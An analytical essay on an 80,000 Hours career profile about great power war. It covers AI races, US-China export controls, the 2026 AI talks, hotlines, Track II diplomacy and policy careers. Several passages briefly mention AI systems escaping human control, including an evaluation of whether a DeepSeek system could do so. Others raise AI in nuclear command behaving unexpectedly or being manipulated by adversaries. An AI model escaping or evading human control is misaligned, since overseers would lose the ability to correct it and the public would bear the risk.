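A government that decides against an attack may still race to develop advanced AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon examine the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Rendall and colleagues think the worst result would be a loss of human control over AI, which racing could make more likely by leaving less time for safety.

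*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the competition between superpowers and finds that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. The result depends on each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and the degree of uncertainty. These conditions look narrow at present, although the paper reports signs of a shift. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

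It is debatable whether the present competition is an arms race. The reading list in the 80,000 Hours profile includes defence analyst Paul Scharre's article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. American officials, however, have treated it as one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes a Pentagon memo from January 2026 that refers to "the AI arms race" as an established fact. Singh objects that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. Rendall and colleagues don't think China appears bent on racing to superintelligence yet. If they are right, American officials may be helping to create the race they describe.

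### How AI could speed up escalation

AI could also make a crisis harder to control, even if neither government wanted a war over AI. This danger doesn't depend on superintelligence or a decisive lead.

Clare expects pressure to put AI into nuclear command systems to process data and reach decisions faster. He worries that these systems could behave unexpectedly in a nuclear crisis, as AI systems are known to do in new environments. Several governments have given assurances about human control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would maintain that control. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to automate launch decisions, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find the same idea attractive.

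Requiring a human to make the final decision may also be less of a safeguard than it seems. Officials with minutes to decide could come to rely on an AI's advice, and an adversary might have manipulated the system or its data. The political scientist Kenneth Payne argues that AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Today's models learn partly from human writing, so they may not make that assumption, but they can pick up human biases.

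Autonomous weapons could react faster than commanders can follow, leaving little time to find out whether an attack was a mistake. In 1962, a U-2 pilot who strayed into Soviet airspace had time to turn back. If weapons on both sides responded within seconds, a similar error might start a battle before the two governments had spoken.

AI could also reduce some of these risks. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to misjudge a rival under stress. Those benefits depend on reliable systems that both sides trust. The pressure to act faster may well come first, because it can arise even if only one side fears being too slow.

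### Export controls and the 2026 talks

Clare points to American controls on AI chip exports as evidence of tension, but he hopes that the two countries will find shared interests in AI. In 2026 they tightened the controls while talking about cooperation.

In September the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Such a channel could help with accidents and misunderstandings, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

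The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, added little detail. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account had one line on the subject, saying that AI should be "always under human control".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then spoke only of "major" military actions. The difference matters because a small automated clash could grow into a major one. Thorbecke called the agreement the lowest bar for cooperation she could imagine.

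Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around its export controls by renting computing power abroad (BIS 2026). Data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

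The controls may lower the risk of war by slowing China's military use of AI and making American leaders less afraid of falling behind, but they also raise it by giving China more reason to fear a lasting American lead. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed up the country's drive for self-sufficiency.

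Taiwan makes the effect harder to predict. The island supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. If China becomes less dependent on foreign chips, it may also lose less from a war that stops Taiwan's production.

Cooperation on safety looks more promising than the summits suggest. Only 3.6% of 857 Chinese model releases from 2021 to September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer, according to an analysis Thorbecke cites. Since then, however, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside tests of extreme risks, and DeepSeek has hired an outside evaluator to check whether one of its systems could escape human control. A Chinese government framework released in September also added loss of control to its list of risks. These steps serve China's own interests, so they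 don't depend on trust between the two governments.

They could make a race less reckless, but they don't solve the commitment problem. None of the results announced in September or November limits what either country could do with a decisive AI lead, and Bessent still wants American companies to keep their lead.

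## The career advice and how the profile was received

### Whether to work on war at all

Clare advises most readers to work on something other than great power war. He thinks preventing war could be the best career for some people, but that someone who could work equally well on war or on a narrower danger, such as engineered pandemics, should probably choose the narrower one.

One reason is that so many people already work on war. Clare's estimate of about 13,000 people is about 33 times the 400 then working on existential risks from AI. The AI field has since grown. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of around 1,000 people for AI alignment and control, which aim to make AI systems do what people intend and to contain those that don't. That would cut the ratio to 13 to one. On its main list of problems, 80,000 Hours gives a looser figure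 of "less than 10,000" for everyone working to reduce risks from AI. More people still work on war, especially as Clare's total leaves out other countries, but the gap may be much smaller than in 2023.

The other reason is that the risk of war is hard to reduce. Easing tension between great powers would lower all five of the risks that Clare adds up in his extinction estimate, but he guesses that reducing the chance of war is at least ten times harder than reducing one of those risks by the same amount. Five times the benefit for ten times the effort is half the return, so he thinks a reader should be at least two or three times more effective at working on war than at working on one of those risks before choosing it. He warns that this is very rough and could easily be wrong.

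The bar may be higher than that. Multiplying by five assumes that the risks are equal and that each comes entirely from war, but Clare attributes only half of the nuclear risk to war. Someone who made nuclear weapons safer could reduce the other half too. Clare puts the total risk from war at 0.025% and the total nuclear risk at 0.01%, so preventing war is worth only 2.5 times as much as an equal cut in nuclear risk. A reader would then have to be four times better suited to preventing war. But these numbers leave out the harm that tension does without a war. If most of the danger comes from failures of cooperation, as Clare concluded in 2021, easing tension is worth more than this calculation implies.

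It is also hard to know which foreign policies to support. Suppose nuclear weapons make a war ten times deadlier but ten times less likely. The expected number of deaths is the same as without them, and a small change in either number would determine whether the weapons do more good or harm. Clare thinks both numbers could plausibly be around ten. Someone who gains influence over such a policy could therefore make things worse. Clare suggests trying to improve decisions case by case instead of campaigning for particular policies. Everyone else in the field faces the same uncertainty, so a newcomer can still help by judging better than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

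### What Clare recommends working on

Clare recommends five issues to readers who still want to work on war. He chose them after talking to experts, and he thinks some of them are more neglected and easier to make progress on than great power diplomacy in general.

Clare would like more people to become experts on the riskiest relationships between countries, such as the one between the United States and China. Leaders sometimes misread a rival, and someone who understands both American policymaking and Chinese history and politics can help them avoid that. These experts can translate and explain influential Chinese texts, as the Center for Strategic Translation does. They can also organise Track II diplomacy (talks between unofficial representatives of rival countries).

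Clare also lists crisis management, because small disputes can escalate quickly. A researcher could work on hotlines between governments or study how a new weapon might affect a crisis. He cites Thomas Schelling as a model, whose research on crisis communication helped motivate the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Clare also wants better analysis of major foreign policies. An analyst could try to predict the effects of sanctions or export controls, including whether they make war more likely, and a journalist could scrutinise these policies from outside government. He suggests using forecasting in these decisions, which agencies have barely tried. Of the hundreds of thousands of intelligence reports produced over two decades, only about 10 or 20 cited crowd-sourced forecasts.

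The last two issues concern weapons of mass destruction. At the international level, researchers could study proposals for agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons or military AI. At the national level, they could look for ways a country's own controls might fail, or study whether AI and better satellite images will make false alarms more or less common. The national work may be the most tractable of all the issues, since a government can fix its own warning systems without a rival's consent.

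Clare is less sure about trying to change domestic politics, for example by helping to elect less warlike politicians.

### Whether Track II talks work

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* (2024) explains how unofficial talks might influence governments. Participants usually brief their officials afterwards, so information about a rival's intentions can reach policymakers even when official contacts have broken down. Experts can also solve technical problems that diplomats lack the time or knowledge to tackle. During the Cold War, the United States wanted inspectors to check for secret nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union objected. Scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, proposed sealed earthquake detectors instead. The two governments never used them, but the idea helped advance the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

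Clare's example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had argued to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash that such defences would speed up the arms race, and some of those colleagues had access to Soviet leaders. But the leaders also wanted an arms control success and may already have doubted that the defences would work, so they might have signed without hearing from the scientists.

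There is little statistical evidence on whether unofficial talks help. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. Founders Pledge considers this weak evidence, because the conflicts that attract both kinds of talks may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier to settle.

The case for funding such talks therefore depends on a small chance of a large success at a low price. A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Founders Pledge has funded several dialogues between Americans and Chinese, so it is not a neutral judge of their value. According to its *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, a $200,000 grant it made revived the only dialogue between the two countries on strategic nuclear issues, which was close to collapse for lack of money. Chinese delegates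 there reportedly gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Those assurances can't be taken at face value, but it is remarkable that such a small sum decided whether the meeting took place, and this supports Clare's view that parts of this crowded field are neglected.

### Whether hotlines work

Hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. In 2001, an American spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after an encounter with Chinese fighters, and Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated attempts to reach them. Beijing also failed to take an American call during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon. War on the Rocks reports that the two countries have agreed on several crisis links, but that Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis.

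The reasons seem to be political, so better equipment won't help much. Chinese leaders reach decisions through slow consultation, which leaves no room for rival generals to negotiate by telephone, as Fortune (2023) explains. They also suspect that Americans want hotlines so the US can provoke China and then talk its way out of the consequences. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a related fear among defence scholars that having a way to calm a crisis could encourage an adversary to take more risks. But it also finds that Beijing sees some benefits in hotlines, such as being able to signal its intentions.

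The Cold War offers better evidence, but not much. In December 1984, the Soviet Union reportedly used its hotline to warn the United States about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg. The missile crashed in Finland instead.

The United States and China are still trying to improve their crisis communications. Military officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels. This was the working group's fourth meeting, according to a Chinese defence ministry statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither article mentions a commitment to answer calls.

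The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi announced in September could run into the same problem. The headline of ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens it to a nuclear hotline, and both governments confirmed the plan in nearly identical words. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that they were still developing it on 12 November. Someone who follows Clare's suggestion might therefore do more good by finding out what would make Chinese officials use a hotline than by proposing another one.

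### Where to work, and what has dated

Clare focuses on the US government because it is large and influential. He describes four kinds of role there. Intelligence analysts work out what rivals can do and what they want. Decision-makers, who may be political appointees or career civil servants, turn that research into policy. Programme managers are less visible but can control large budgets. The State Department's Global Threat Reduction programme, for example, spends about $90 million a year to stop the spread of dangerous weapons, according to a budget document for 2023. Diplomats work with other countries to carry out policies.

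People usually enter policy work through a master's degree in policy or a law degree, preferably in Washington, along with a policy fellowship. People who aren't US citizens often can't get national security jobs, but Clare thinks they could do a lot of good in other influential countries, such as India or a major NATO member. He is much less certain how anyone could improve policy in Russia or China.

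Think tanks offer more time for research and a chance to build a reputation, and many people move between them and government. Clare suggests broad institutions such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as well as specialised ones such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works on AI. He is less enthusiastic about universities, because he thinks the field needs people who can carry out policies more than it needs further research. Still, a doctorate can help someone compete for a senior post.

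Clare thinks people will probably need to combine foreign policy with expertise in another important area wherever they work, such as China and its language, AI risk or engineered pandemics. Few people have both kinds of expertise. A reviewer told him that this advice applies most to think tank staff, less to congressional staff and least to Foreign Service officers, the State Department's career diplomats. Clare's own move from research on war to AI governance fits the advice.

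His suggestions about government jobs have dated most. A note in the 80,000 Hours profile still names the US Agency for International Development as a possible employer, although the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. The State Department has lost a lot of experience too. In *At the Breaking Point* (2025), the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, calculated that as many as one in four career diplomats had left since January 2025. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* reports that the number of the most senior diplomats fell from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026.

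These departures barely affect Clare's estimate of how many people work on war. He mentions that the State Department has about 13,000 Foreign Service members, which coincidentally matches his total. If a quarter of them left, and 5% of their effort had gone to the issues in the profile, his total would fall by about 160. Losing senior people may matter more, because they have the contacts and judgement that a crisis requires.

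The job also seems to have become harder. In the union's latest survey, reported in AFSA's *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026), 89% of respondents said policy changes had hindered their ability to advance American priorities. Some 56% cited harm to national security and crisis response, which is close to the work Clare wants more people to do. AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) also accuses the administration of imposing loyalty tests and changing the rules on hiring and firing "on a whim". A union has reason to stress its members' grievances, and unhappy diplomats may have been more likely to respond. Even so, nearly two-thirds of respondents said they would choose the career again.

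Clare expected readers to build expertise and contacts over many years and use them once they had influence. That plan is riskier when a government can remove experienced staff quickly. Skills that are also useful outside government, such as Mandarin or knowledge of AI, offer some protection.

### What readers said

Clare's forum summary of the 80,000 Hours profile, posted on 7 July 2023, drew six comments. His post on World War III the year before had drawn 21, and one of Vasco Grilo's later posts arguing that the extinction estimates were too high drew 29. Commenters on the summary mostly suggested other things to work on and hardly discussed the estimates.

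One reader questioned the profile's statement that the war in Ukraine had killed "hundreds of thousands" of people, because the estimates the reader had found were nearer 100,000. Clare agreed and promised to change it to either about 100,000 deaths or hundreds of thousands of casualties, which include the wounded. The profile now uses the second wording.

Another reader wanted more attention to arms companies, which lobby politicians and fund think tanks and universities. The reader also asked 80,000 Hours to promote the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for military restraint. Clare thought the influence of arms companies deserved more study but doubted that much could be done about it. He considered Quincy controversial and sometimes dogmatic, and couldn't tell whether its influence was good or bad. He therefore advised against adding it to the 80,000 Hours job board for now.

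The reply was that Quincy's staff disagree among themselves and that few others make the case for restraint. The job board already listed think tanks that the commenter saw as more favourable to intervention, so leaving Quincy out could tilt the board that way. This is a fair point, given how uncertain Clare is about which policies are beneficial. If experts can't agree on when deterrence works, a careers organisation has little basis for excluding one side of the argument. Clare mentions that defence companies gain from higher military spending, but none of the profile's five issues deals with that.

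A third suggestion was to help countries outside a war survive the loss of trade, food and fuel. This wouldn't prevent the war, as the commenter acknowledged, but it could also help after a pandemic or a solar storm. Clare didn't reply. The idea would fill a gap in his recommendations. He thinks a war that leaves survivors is much more likely than one that kills everyone, but all five of his issues concern preventing or limiting wars.

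### Its rank at 80,000 Hours

In 2022, 80,000 Hours called great power conflict a "potential highest priority area". When the full profile appeared in 2023, the organisation recommended working on the problem but considered it less pressing than its highest priorities, mainly because it seemed less neglected and harder to solve.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* announced a single ranked list and moved nuclear weapons under great power conflict, on the grounds that they are central to the most worrying wars. By early 2026, great power conflict ranked below power-seeking AI systems, the use of AI to concentrate power, engineered pandemics and a group of "emerging challenges" mostly related to AI. It ranked above factory farming, global health and climate change.

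The 80,000 Hours profile now calls war "among the top problems we’ll face as humanity develops advanced AI systems". That gives war a higher priority than the 2023 verdict did, but Clare's headline estimates are the same, so new evidence about the likelihood of war probably doesn't explain the change. A more likely reason is that 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on the transition to advanced AI. It has since stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to that transition, and warns that its views on them may go out of date. It is also "pretty sure" that its ranking is wrong in some ways.

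The list has reached at least one military readership. Small Wars Journal reprinted it on 22 January 2026 as *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?*, with great power conflict fifth of nine problems. The reprint contains only the introduction and the names of the problems, so its readers could see that 80,000 Hours ranks AI above great power conflict, but not Clare's reasons for worrying about war.
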